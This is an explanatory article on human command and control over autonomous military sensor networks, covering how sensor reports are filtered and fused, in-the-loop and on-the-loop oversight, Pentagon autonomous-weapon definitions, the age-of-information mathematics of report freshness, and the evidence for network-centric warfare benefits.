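# Human command and control over autonomous military sensor networks

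## What a military sensor network is, and what command and control mean

A military sensor network is a collection of small computers, called nodes, that carry sensors, share data by radio or cable, and work largely without operators. The nodes measure physical signals such as ground vibration, sound, heat or radar echoes. They turn these measurements into status information, meaning reports on the position, condition or activity of enemy forces, friendly units, individual soldiers or equipment. Many networks only produce these reports. Others also send them to weapons, and in a few designs the nodes are weapons themselves.

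Several different kinds of equipment fit this description. Unattended ground sensors are hidden beside roads and borders and detect the vibration, noise or magnetic disturbance of passing people and vehicles. Undersea arrays are strings of microphones, usually cabled to shore, that detect submarines by their sound. Air-defence radars exchange data on aircraft and missiles, so that one battery can use what another has detected. Drones carry cameras and radio receivers over ground where nobody could plant a sensor. Satellites photograph the surface and detect the heat of missile launches. Sensors on soldiers' bodies report location and injury, while sensors inside vehicles and ships report wear in engines and gearboxes before a part breaks.

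### The path of one report

When a heavy truck drives past a line of ground sensors, its weight shakes the soil, and the nearest node converts the shaking into an electrical signal, which it samples thousands of times a second. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, collected signals of this kind from 75 nodes at the Marine Corps base at Twentynine Palms, California. *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019) later used the recordings, which contain 4,960 samples a second, to test its method. At that rate, 75 nodes would together produce 372,000 readings a second. Almost all would be of empty desert, because a vehicle is close to any one node only briefly.

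The node therefore has to filter. *Context Aware Multisensor Image Fusion for Military Sensor Networks* (2011) describes a design in which each node compares the strength of every new signal with a preset threshold. If the signal is stronger, the node sends a message to its cluster head, the node that collects reports for a small neighbourhood. But wind or a distant generator can raise the background noise above the threshold and cause a false alarm (a report of a target where there is none). The researchers who worked on the Twentynine Palms recordings used a detector that adjusts its threshold as conditions change, to keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant. They then cut the signal into slices of about 0.4 seconds and used software to classify each slice as the vibration of an amphibious assault vehicle or of a heavy truck known as the Dragon Wagon.

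The node typically sends a short message giving its identity, the time, the signal strength and perhaps a guess at the type of vehicle. A stronger signal usually means a nearer target, so software that receives messages from several neighbouring nodes can work out roughly where the truck is. Combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is there is called fusion. As more messages arrive, the software joins successive estimates into a track, a record of one object's movement. A relay aircraft or a satellite link may carry the track to a headquarters, where it appears as a symbol on the common operating picture, a display of fused reports shared by several commanders.

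Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines information from many sources on the scale of a national war. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists its inputs as drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic detection arrays, electronic-warfare receivers, allied intelligence, and sightings that civilians submit through a chatbot. A ground sensor's message is one of many inputs to the map that users see.

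In an optional last step, an officer at the display, or software behind it, assigns a weapon to the track and sends that weapon the target's coordinates. The military calls this connection the sensor-to-shooter link, a term used in the National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a study of American command systems by a body that advises the US government.

Before the officer sees anything, software has determined whether the vibration was strong enough to count, what sort of vehicle caused it, and whether two nodes detected one truck or two. The officer then sees one symbol. The officer cannot see the signals that fell below the threshold, or the other ways the reports could have been combined, unless somebody designed the display to show them.

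### What such networks have in common

Engineers have found the category hard to define. The National Research Council's *Embedded, Everywhere* (2001) set out a research agenda for what it called networked systems of embedded computers, meaning computers built into other things and connected to each other. It listed general characteristics of these systems rather than attempting a rigid definition. Its examples came from cars and farms as well as defence, but the characteristics closely fit a military sensor network.

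The first is a large number of interacting nodes. Two computers are too few. The committee was most interested in systems with thousands of nodes, and it expected military networks to reach millions, spread "from the seabed to satellites". Some experimental networks, such as the one tested at Twentynine Palms, fell far short of that forecast.

Such a system also operates largely without human intervention. The committee allowed that a network might inform human operators and need some supervision from them, but often it is part of an automatic control loop in which it measures, computes a response and carries it out. A simple example is an irrigation system that opens a valve when the soil dries. The concept therefore included networks that act, as well as networks that only report, from the start.

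These systems are closely coupled to the physical world, unlike office computing, so a failure can do more than interrupt people's work. If a network that steers a ship fails, for example, the ship may collide with something. This coupling also makes each node's location matter in a way that a desktop computer's does not, because a report of a passing truck is of little use without knowing where the node is.

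Energy is also scarce wherever nodes run on batteries. The committee reasons that a small node's battery limits the total number of bits it can process or transmit in its life. Software can reclaim memory, and a delayed message can go out when the channel clears, but spent energy is lost unless somebody replaces the battery or the node can draw on another source. Communication often uses the most energy, so the node in the truck example sends a short message instead of the raw vibration data. Every status report slightly shortens the life of the node that sends it.

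Making nodes smaller tightens the constraint. *A Survey of Active Attacks on Wireless Sensor Networks and their Countermeasures* (2017) tabulates three generations of node by size: a large shoe box or bigger in the 1980s and 1990s, between a pack of cards and a small shoe box in 2000–2003, and a dust particle in 2010. The last entry looks like an old forecast that nobody updated, because its manufacturers are listed as one named company "and others to be formed".

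Finally, nodes join, leave and fail while the network is running, and the rest must keep working. The committee contrasted highly engineered systems, such as one that monitors a ship's engine, where designers fix every element in advance, with ad hoc systems, such as a battlefield sensor network, whose overall configuration nobody fully controls. A commander who relies on a battlefield network in its third week may be relying on different nodes from the ones engineers tested, and the committee took the consequences for reliability seriously.

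### Command, control and delegation

Armed forces use the word "control" differently from engineers, who speak of an "automatic control loop", and always use it alongside "command". The 1999 study reprinted the US Defense Department's definitions as of December 1998. They define command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, including responsibility for using available resources effectively and for planning and directing what the force does. Control is authority "which may be less than full command" over part of the activities of subordinate or other organisations.

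Command is the lawful authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do. A colonel who orders her battalion to hold a bridge until dawn is exercising command. Control is directing and correcting how an order is carried out. When her operations officer sees vehicles on the display and moves a company to the eastern bank without changing her order, he is exercising control.

Delegation means giving a subordinate or a machine permission to act within stated limits without asking again. The colonel delegates when she tells a company commander that he may fire on any armoured vehicle that enters the eastern approach after midnight. Her limits are a place, a time and a type of target. A human subordinate can recognise when an order no longer makes sense, for example if the armoured vehicles turn out to be ambulances. People disagree about whether a machine can receive an order in the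 same sense, and the old definition does little to settle this, because a node has no rank and is not legally anyone's subordinate.

Status information supports all three activities but doesn't replace any of them. The 1999 study used the term "situational awareness" for knowing where one's own side and the enemy are, and in what state. It described this knowledge as necessary for better decisions but not a guarantee of them. A commander still has to allow for tired troops, doubtful data and what the enemy may do next.

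### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a machine needs a person's approval to act, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. For example, a radar detects an incoming missile and a computer selects an interceptor. With a human in the loop, the interceptor launches only after an operator presses a key. With a human on the loop, it launches after a ten-second countdown unless the operator cancels.

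The operator can prevent the launch in both arrangements. If he does nothing, because he is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a broken radio link, the system can fire only in the second. An army could switch between the two by changing a software setting, without altering the radar or the interceptor.

Anduril, an American defence company, has reportedly marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who can step in while the drone runs the mission. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from mid-2026, cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to engage or abort, which is a human in the loop. This evidence is a company's account of its own product, but it shows why readers cannot tell from a specification sheet alone which arrangement is in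 force.

Officials use phrases such as "in the loop" loosely. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the department's directive on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz had argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American policy contains no such requirement and that Pentagon officials were among those who kept citing it. The policy's wording favours Horowitz, because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person might meet that standard by approving each shot or by deciding beforehand where and when a weapon may operate.

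### Networks that report and networks connected to weapons

*Accurate and Robust Localization Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) mentions networks of both sorts. VigilNet, a surveillance network, tracks objects in enemy territory and reports their positions to soldiers. A counter-sniper network measures when the shock wave of a gunshot reaches each of several microphones and calculates the shooter's position from the differences in arrival time. Both networks produce reports, and a person decides what to do about them. The third network is a minefield, a physical obstacle that can destroy a tank. Its anti-tank mines communicate with one another and change position in response to an attack to keep obstructing the enemy.

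A false report from VigilNet may send a patrol to an empty field or lead an officer to order fire on the wrong place. In both cases, a person has a chance to question the report before acting on it. Connecting the network to a weapon can remove that chance, depending on how much the weapon does without human input.

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, arguably qualifies. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can override,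 which the department calls operator-supervised.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank candidates, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security matches "human in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, and describes the first match as rough. It is rough because the Pentagon's categories depend on who selects the target, whereas the loop phrases describe whether the action waits for approval. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target, even though nobody approves its actions in flight.

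The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a network that only reports. It also excludes mines, so it seems not to cover the self-organising minefield either, even though the minefield's nodes carry explosives. These exclusions are in the January 2023 text. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days.

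Bondar and Mande want that update to change what counts as an autonomous weapon system. They argue that the Pentagon's test is based on function, and that software that fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns weapons can perform the function as well as any missile. They would therefore count such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right whenever it can select and engage targets without a human operator. The existing categories arguably cover much targeting software already, since a semi-autonomous weapon may cue and prioritise targets so long as an operator chooses among them. Their proposal makes a difference only where no operator chooses, a stage they expect the software to reach soon. But they are right that the sensors do not distinguish the two kinds of network, since the same acoustic array can supply data for a map or a strike drone with no change to any node.

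American doctrine has begun to allow for that. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that revised targeting principles approved in April foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. Initiating an action means starting it and letting it run unless someone stops it. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

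Command cannot literally mean making "every decision". Even with the truck at the start of the path, software chose the threshold, identified the vehicle and merged the reports before any commander knew of it. Few people would say that the commander had lost command because of that, but most would if the network had also chosen the target and fired without any limits that she had set. The limit of delegation lies somewhere between those two cases, and anyone who fields such a network has to work out which decisions it can make while a person still commands.

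## Continuously updated status information and how old it is

Whether a commander can leave a decision to a network depends partly on how closely its reports match current conditions on the ground. The National Research Council's 2001 study listed four military uses of networked sensors: battlefield surveillance, monitoring the condition and location of vehicles and supplies, monitoring the health of personnel, and giving people in the field access to all this information.

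### What armed forces want to know

Older battlefield sensors were large and expensive and took big teams to install, so armies placed only a few. The committee expected cheap, even disposable, nodes to replace them. Aircraft could drop these nodes, artillery could fire them into place, and soldiers securing a building could set them by hand. Placing nodes close together also makes detection easier. A node near the road picks up a stronger signal from a passing truck and has fewer vehicles within range at once, so software can more easily match each signal to its vehicle.

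Nodes around a camp or ahead of moving troops would give early warning of infiltrators, and the committee thought the nodes might let a small force operate as securely as a larger one. Nodes that identified enemy vehicles would also help distant weapons stop or divert an advance.

A force would detect wear in its own vehicles and aircraft with small devices that measure vibration and temperature and evaluate the readings on the spot. Prototypes were already monitoring power plants aboard Navy ships. A force also needs to know where its vehicles are, and American units later tracked many of theirs by satellite in Iraq.

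The committee described monitoring soldiers' health as an emerging requirement. Soldiers would wear sensors that report their positions within the platoon, track several body measurements at once, detect injuries and alert others. The same technology might detect a chemical or biological attack. The equipment would have to stay cool enough to wear, run on little power and keep its data secure, since an enemy who could read the data would learn where the platoon was and how many soldiers were hurt. The study described what troops needed but reported no trial, so it does not show that medics would reach casualties sooner. If a sensor stopped reporting, a medic also could not tell from that alone whether the soldier had died or the battery had run out.

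The committee imagined soldiers seeing the exact locations of teammates and enemies and the readiness of equipment, with commanders at several levels using the same data. The radio links carrying this data would have to resist jamming and avoid detection, because a node that transmits often may reveal its location.

### From a vibration reading to a repair order

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, distinguishes three kinds of maintenance using the example of an army replacing a tyre. Reactive maintenance replaces the tyre after it bursts, preventive maintenance replaces it every 30,000 miles whatever its condition, and predictive maintenance replaces it when sensor readings and past records indicate that it is close to failing. A burst tyre can damage the suspension and injure the crew, while a fixed schedule can waste good tyres. Condition-based maintenance,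 which GAO counts as predictive, means doing maintenance when evidence shows a need for it.

Helicopters have for decades carried equipment that monitors their condition, called health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS). Aviation Today's *HUMS Technology* (2012) describes a basic system in which sensors record vibration at the rotors, engines, gearboxes and drive shafts. Software reduces each recording to a few basic characteristics and compares them with thresholds to determine whether the aircraft can fly or needs maintenance.

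Kip Freeman, a director at the supplier Goodrich, told the magazine that a system based on vibration alone can catch a gross defect a few flight hours before a part breaks, but that it can also reduce readiness, presumably because a false alarm grounds a healthy helicopter. More complete systems also record when the aircraft exceeds its limits and which manoeuvre it was flying. This helps because a gearbox vibrates differently in a hover than in a hard turn. Goodrich sold health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), so Freeman had a commercial reason to recommend more of this equipment.

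An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The US Navy built a system for its H-60 helicopters that detects events in the data and issues a report after the flight. *Study on the Impact of Post-Flight CBM Reporting on Readiness and Maintenance* (2017) notes that a new policy required units to follow the guidance in these reports. A mechanic then inspects the suspect part and, if necessary, orders a replacement. Ordering can delay the repair, and in 2022 the services were only beginning to let units order parts before the old ones broke. The mechanic's findings should also go into the records, because without them nobody can tell whether the alert threshold was right.

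Monitoring can also change the maintenance schedule for a whole fleet. *Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)* describes an Apache helicopter component that the US Army used to overhaul every 1,000 flight hours. The Army extended the interval to 1,250 hours in July 2011 and to 1,500 in April 2013. Extending the interval for a fleet is a smaller change than repairing each aircraft according to its own readings. GAO found in 2022 that the Army still did not regularly use predictive maintenance on any aircraft to postpone scheduled work or replace parts, 20 years after the Pentagon's first policy on the subject.

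The services nevertheless report large benefits. Sensors on one Apache detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that replacing faulty parts early, including cracked bearings, prevented 29 emergency landings by H-1 helicopters. After 18 months of predictive maintenance, the Marine Corps reported that its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32 percent less time out of service and needed 69 percent fewer hours of maintenance. Their availability, which matters most to a commander counting vehicles before an operation, rose by only 6 percent.

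GAO accepted that predictive maintenance can work but found that the services generally had no measures for evaluating it. Army aviation officials said they could give examples of success but lacked the data to show cause and effect. Breakdowns might also fall because a unit received newer parts or flew less. Avoided accidents are even harder to count because nobody can observe what would have happened if a replaced gearbox had stayed in the helicopter.

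Counting individual decisions can help show what caused the savings, because it ties each saving to a particular reading, which a fleet-wide average cannot do. *Achieving HUMS Program Financial Benefits* describes how the Royal Canadian Air Force and Bell Helicopter did this for 85 Griffon helicopters. They compiled every event between 2008 and 2012 in which the monitoring data justified departing from a maintenance task or an inspection, and compared the savings with the programme's yearly cost.

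Seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open in January 2026, including those for the Army and the Air Force to set measurable goals for evaluating predictive maintenance. The Navy had carried out the equivalent recommendation by adopting measures such as the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour.

### Age, delay and reporting rate

A vibration report can usually wait until the helicopter lands, because the gearbox does not wear when nobody is flying it. The position of an enemy vehicle loses its value much faster. Engineers measure how current a report is by its age of information, which Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define as follows:

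age at time t = t − u

Here u is the latest time at which the source generated any report that the receiver has, so an old message that arrives late does not reduce the age. Between reports, the age grows by one second every second. When a newer report arrives, the age drops to the time that report spent in transit, then starts growing again. A graph of age against time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

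A report's delay is the time it takes to arrive, while its age also includes the time since it arrived. Suppose a supply truck reports its position every ten minutes and each message takes two seconds to reach headquarters. The age of the latest report climbs from two seconds to just over ten minutes before the next one arrives, and averages about five minutes. Halving the delay would lower the average age by one second, while halving the interval between reports would cut it to about two and a half minutes.

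Even when the reporting rate and the delay are constant, the average age also depends on how evenly the reports are spaced. If the truck sends the same number of reports at random times, the average age doubles to about ten minutes, because some gaps are short and others long, and more of the time falls in the long ones.

An average can also mislead a commander who needs a guarantee. If the truck reports every ten minutes, its last reported position is more than five minutes old about half the time. Yates and colleagues describe measuring the fraction of time that the age exceeds a chosen limit. An officer who must not fire on positions more than a minute old would learn more from that fraction than from the average.

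### Why more frequent reports can make the picture older

The truck's messages had the radio channel to themselves. When messages have to queue, sending more of them can increase their age. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser worked this out in 2012 for a simple case, and Yates and colleagues reproduce the result. One source sends reports through a single channel that transmits them in the order they arrive. The source generates its reports at random moments, in what mathematicians call a Poisson process, and the time needed to transmit each one varies randomly according to an exponential distribution. The average age is then:

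average age = (1/m) × (1 + 1/r + r²/(1 − r))

The service rate m is the average number of reports the channel can transmit per second. The load r is the rate at which the source generates reports, divided by m, and must be below 1. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents transmission time. The 1/r term reflects the gaps between reports and shrinks as the source reports more often. The last term reflects queuing and grows without limit as the load approaches 1.

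The table shows the formula's results for a channel that takes one second on average to transmit a report. It also shows the average delay, including time in the queue, calculated with the standard formula for the same kind of queue.

| Load | Average gap between reports | Average delay | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 s | 1.1 s | 11.0 s |
| 0.53 | 1.9 s | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| 0.9 | 1.1 s | 10.0 s | 10.2 s |
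| 0.99 | 1.0 s | 100 s | 100 s |

At a load of 0.1, reports arrive quickly but rarely, so the receiver mostly waits for the next one. At 0.9, a new report arrives about once a second, but each has spent about ten seconds on the way, mostly in the queue. If a unit reported every 1.1 seconds instead of every 1.9, its status information would be almost three times as old.

The age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, when the channel is idle 47 percent of the time. Carrying as many messages as possible would require a load near 1, while minimising delay alone would require a load near 0. *Age of Information in Practice* (2021) calculates that at the best load for age, the system holds about 1.13 reports on average, counting the one in transmission, so a report is usually being sent and the queue behind it is rarely long.

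The exact numbers depend on assumptions, such as how the source times its reports. At a load of 0.5, the formulas in Yates and colleagues give an average age of about 2.3 seconds for evenly spaced reports and 3.5 seconds for reports sent at random. At a load of 0.9, even spacing lowers the average age from 10.2 seconds to about 5.7. Even with this spacing, the age still rises when the source reports too often.

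Military nodes usually share a channel, which leaves each with less capacity. *Timely Updates By Multiple Sources* (2020), which corrects an earlier analysis of the shared queue, finds that for two sources the sum of the ages of their information is lowest at a total load of about 0.6, or 0.3 each. On the one-second channel, each source would then report about every 3.3 seconds, instead of every 1.9 seconds if it had the channel to itself. If all 75 nodes of the experiment at Twentynine Palms had shared such a channel equally, each could have reported at most once every 75 seconds on average, and that would have used the channel's full capacity.

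### How far a vehicle can move before the next report

A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, covers 4.5 kilometres in five minutes. If the newest report of its position is five minutes old, the vehicle could be anywhere within 4.5 kilometres of that position, an area of about 64 square kilometres. At the best load in the table, the newest report is 3.5 seconds old on average, and the vehicle would travel about 52 metres in that time. At a load of 0.9, it would travel about 153 metres.

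These are upper limits for a vehicle that does not exceed this speed. The vehicle might have stopped, and a road or a river may rule out most of the circle. How much a report's age matters therefore depends on what the network is observing. Yates and colleagues show that as a report ages, its error levels off for some systems and grows exponentially for others. A sentry walking around a camp's fence is a rough example of the first kind, because even an hour-old report of his position can be wrong by no more than the width of the camp. A missile that can change course is much harder to predict.

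How quickly a report goes out of date depends on what it describes. A five-minute delay hardly matters for the location of a fuel dump, but a wounded soldier who was breathing five minutes ago may not be breathing now. A network that applies one age limit to all reports will either send unnecessary updates about the fuel dump or leave the medic with old information.

### A display whose entries differ in age

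A screen can redraw every second and show the correct time while the positions on it are minutes or hours old. *The Age of Information* (2016) gives each source that shares a queue its own age at the receiver. On a common operating picture, a drone might have reported three seconds ago, a supply truck six minutes ago, and a patrol under thick trees 40 minutes ago. If the display draws all three symbols the same way, an officer may measure the distance between the patrol and the truck and use it in a plan, although the two may never have been that far apart at any moment.

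Fusion can make old information harder to notice. For example, software might combine a recent radar reading with an older report from a ground sensor and label the resulting track with the time of the radar reading. The object's position may be current, but its identification as a tank may rest entirely on the older report.

The basic remedy is a time stamp, which the node must add when it takes the measurement, because a stamp that headquarters adds on arrival leaves out the delay. The clocks must also agree. If a node's clock is ten seconds wrong, the software will misplace a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second by 150 metres when it estimates the vehicle's current position.

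A network can also give some reports priority. The Association of American Universities describes work by Eytan Modiano's team at MIT on a control station that receives data from several nodes, such as drones, only one of which can transmit at a time. The team asked how to schedule transmissions to keep the station's data as fresh as possible. If all the nodes matter equally and have equally good links, it makes sense to choose the one whose data are oldest. A commander will usually want to favour some nodes, which leaves older data from the others. This is reasonable as long as the people reading the display know that some nodes are being favoured over others.

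Newer reports can also be sent ahead of older ones. In one scheme that Yates and colleagues analyse, a new report replaces whatever the channel is transmitting. With the one-second channel at a load of 0.9, this cuts the average age from 10.2 seconds to 2.1. But when every transmission takes exactly one second, interrupting too often increases the average age. At three new reports a second, only about 5 percent are fully transmitted before another interrupts them, and the average age rises to 6.7 seconds. Replacing only a report that is still waiting avoids these interruptions. Under the original assumptions, the average age is then about 2.5 seconds at a load of 0.9.

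Discarding old reports works for position updates, because a newer position makes the previous one less useful, but it loses information when the reports describe separate events. If a node detects one truck at 02:10 and another at 02:14, a network that keeps only the newer report loses its record of the first truck.

Sensors that report only changes save radio time and battery power. In *Adaptive Data Update Management in Sensor Networks* (Krishna, 2012), a sensor compares its reading with the value the base station is probably assuming, then decides whether to send it based on the difference, its remaining energy and the time left in the mission. A sensor tracking a parked truck would send almost nothing. The age of a report is then a poor guide to its error, because an hour-old position may be exactly right. Yates and colleagues show mathematically that when a source chooses its reporting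 times based on what it measures, the error no longer depends on age alone. The receiver also needs a way to tell an unchanged truck from a dead node, such as a short message at fixed intervals to confirm that the node is working.

Lost messages weaken all of these remedies, and an enemy may be causing the losses by jamming. If a node reports every ten seconds with negligible delay and no losses, its information is five seconds old on average. Under the general formula in Yates and colleagues, that average rises to 15 seconds if each report has an even chance of getting through, and to 95 seconds if the chance is one in ten. These figures assume that losses occur independently. Jamming that blocked the same share of reports in long stretches would produce longer gaps and a higher average age, and sending more often would not help while the link was completely blocked.

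When the network cannot deliver fresher data, the display can still show how uncertain the old data are. It could fade a vehicle's symbol as its last reported position ages, or draw a circle around the symbol that widens at the vehicle's likely top speed. Too many circles make the screen unreadable, and their size depends on a guess of the vehicle's speed. But an officer who sees a circle covering several villages knows that she must either send a drone to look again or decide without knowing where the vehicle is.

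## The military benefits claimed and the evidence for them

Armed forces pay for sensor networks because they expect a more current, shared picture of the battlefield to help them win. The best-known argument for this is network-centric warfare, which Cebrowski and Garstka set out in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine.

### Four premises and the objections to them

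A 2001 book co-written by Garstka reduced the argument to four premises. A well-networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the information and gives units a common understanding of the situation. That understanding lets units coordinate themselves and commanders decide faster. Together, these changes "dramatically increase mission effectiveness". Each premise relies on the one before it, so the conclusion is weaker if any of them is false.

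The first premise fails if a link has no room for a message or the receiving computer cannot read it. *Network Centric Warfare* (Wilson 2005), a report for the US Congress, describes both problems in Iraq in 2003. At the peak, American forces used about three gigabits per second of communications capacity, roughly 30 times as much as in the 1991 Gulf War, and still often filled every available link. The Pentagon also ran 84 separate secure networks, one for each coalition partner. Staff had to pass planning information to allies by hand, which was too slow to keep up with the fighting.

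Sharing information can also make a commander's picture of the battlefield worse. Some commanders and operations officers in Iraq told the Marine Corps that they felt overloaded, often with information that had little to do with their missions. Wilson also reports a worry that planners were underestimating an enemy's ability to deceive sensors. If a force shares all its sensor data, one deceived sensor can mislead every unit on the network.

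As evidence for the third premise, supporters cited American units that advanced through Iraq in small, scattered groups. Each unit knew where the others were, so nearby units could rush to help one in trouble without holding a formation. Critics replied that both players in a chess game see the whole board, but success depends on knowing which move to make next. Two units with identical displays might also both go to help a third and leave a road undefended.

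The last premise takes little account of the enemy. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied that the 1998 article supported its claim of dominance with studies of how companies use information systems. Unlike a retailer's stock, an enemy can hide and shoot back. Wilson notes a similar doubt about wars the United States had fought, since Panama, Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan were all weak opponents. The drones and support aircraft that supplied much of the information over Iraq were nearly defenceless and could work there only because American aircraft already controlled the sky.

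### Fighter pilots with and without a data link

The best quantitative evidence comes from air combat. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radios with F-15s that also had Link 16, which sends aircraft positions from cockpit to cockpit as data. A radar aircraft directed the F-15s in both groups. Engagements ranged from two fighters against two to eight against 16, and the opposing side always had only voice radios. RAND, an American research institute, tried to explain the results in a 2005 study.

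A controller speaking on a radio channel can pass on about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. RAND analysed an encounter with nine aircraft: four F-15s, four opponents and the radar aircraft. Reading out all nine positions would take 30 seconds, but RAND treated a position as useless after ten because fighters move so fast. The pilot also had to turn the words into a mental map while listening for the next report. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can describe one aircraft accurately, and the pilot sees the positions on a screen.

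| Measure | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, day | 3.10 | 8.11 | Results of the training sorties |
| Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, night | 3.62 | 9.40 | Results of the training sorties |
| Quality of pilots' information | 0.40 | 0.91 | Calculated for the nine-aircraft encounter |
| Quality of pilots' awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | Calculated from the information scores |
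| Quality of pilots' decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Judged from the tactics that the awareness would allow |

In daytime, the F-15s with voice radios lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down, while those with Link 16 lost about 12. The comparison is strong because it covers thousands of sorties by similar aircraft with similar training, and the data link was the main difference between them.

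The other three rows are much weaker evidence because nobody recorded what the pilots knew or decided during the exercise, so RAND estimated it. A position less than a second old scored 1.0, one between one and ten seconds old scored 0.25, and anything older scored 0. RAND then converted these scores into awareness scores by assuming that pilots could still use half of the older positions from memory.

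To assess decisions, RAND asked which tactics each group could have used. Experienced pilots said Link 16 let them start more engagements before fuel ran low, and steer towards an opponent before their own radar had found it. A wingman, who normally protects the leader, could attack as well. Several aircraft could set an ambush, in which one F-15 chased an opponent towards others waiting with their radars off. RAND decided what a pilot would need to know for each tactic and concluded that only the Link 16 group knew enough to use all four well.

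RAND's scoring method therefore makes the decision scores rise with the quality of information, so the scores cannot confirm that better information led to better decisions. The pilots' accounts make this plausible, but RAND formally interviewed only two, one of whom had been a key participant in the exercise, and discussed its findings with four more. RAND concedes that its analysis is "not fully conclusive because of lack of data", yet the report's conclusion describes the theory as validated. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which promoted network-centric warfare, sponsored the study, and Garstka himself monitored the project. These problems do not affect the kill ratios, which the Air Force had already published.

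RAND chose air combat partly because it is simple. Only a few aircraft take part, each with a trained pilot, and there are fewer places to hide in the sky than in a town. A ground sensor network has many more nodes, most of them unattended, and the enemy may look like civilians.

### A networked brigade on the ground

RAND's other 2005 study looked at the Stryker brigade, a US Army formation of several thousand soldiers who ride in eight-wheeled armoured vehicles linked by a digital command system. It used a May 2003 exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says* reported that the brigade had better networks, a significant information advantage and greater effectiveness than a light infantry brigade without digital equipment. The Stryker brigade had about one casualty for every enemy casualty,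 while the light infantry had about ten.

That is a larger improvement than the fighter pilots achieved, but it is harder to interpret. Light infantry mostly fight on foot, while the Stryker brigade had armoured vehicles and more reconnaissance troops as well as the network, and any of these could have reduced casualties. The exercise shows that the combination did better. To measure the network's contribution, the Army would have had to run the same brigade through the same attack with the digital system switched off.

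The system also worked less well in the field. According to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), Army analysts who studied the first Stryker brigade in Iraq said its command systems needed significant improvements. They reported slow performance, overheating, maintenance trouble and difficulty exchanging data with other systems.

Researchers working for the Pentagon later compared three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. Two were Stryker brigades with digital networks, and the third, the 101st Airborne Division, had only limited digital communications. The researchers concluded that leadership, training and tactics were just as important as networking for success in stability operations. This comparison has its own weakness, because the units served at different times and the insurgency changed. Still, it fits poorly with Garstka's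 claim, reported by the military electronics association AFCEA, that the case studies showed networked forces outfighting others across the board.

### Friendly-force tracking in Iraq

Blue Force Tracker, the most popular network of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, tracked the Americans' own forces. Its portable computers find their position by GPS and transmit it by satellite. Each unit carrying one appears as a blue icon on the others' displays, and clicking on the icon shows the unit's speed and direction. Tank crews used the system to find their way through sandstorms. In vehicles that had it, it largely replaced paper maps and routine voice reports of position.

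Many senior officers credited the tracker with reducing deaths from friendly fire. According to Wilson, friendly fire caused about 24 percent of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and about 11 percent of the 115 during major combat in 2003. These percentages correspond to roughly 35 and 13 deaths.

Knowing where your own troops are should help prevent friendly fire, so the tracker probably caused some of the fall in deaths. It is unclear from the figures how much, because the two wars differed in length, terrain and the way the armies fought, and only some vehicles in 2003 carried the equipment. Friendly fire also tends to kill several people at once, so a handful of incidents could account for a difference of 22 deaths. A better test would compare units with and without trackers in the same campaign, counting near misses as well as deaths.

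Official studies of the campaign offer more detail, but they did not start from a neutral position. The Office of Force Transformation commissioned several, including the U.S. Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, which covered the Army's V Corps and its 3rd Infantry Division. *US/UK Coalition Combat Operations during Operation Iraqi Freedom* set out to describe how coalition forces "were able to exploit the power of network-enabled capabilities". A study with that purpose can explain how soldiers used the tracker, but it is less likely to examine battles in which the tracker made no difference.

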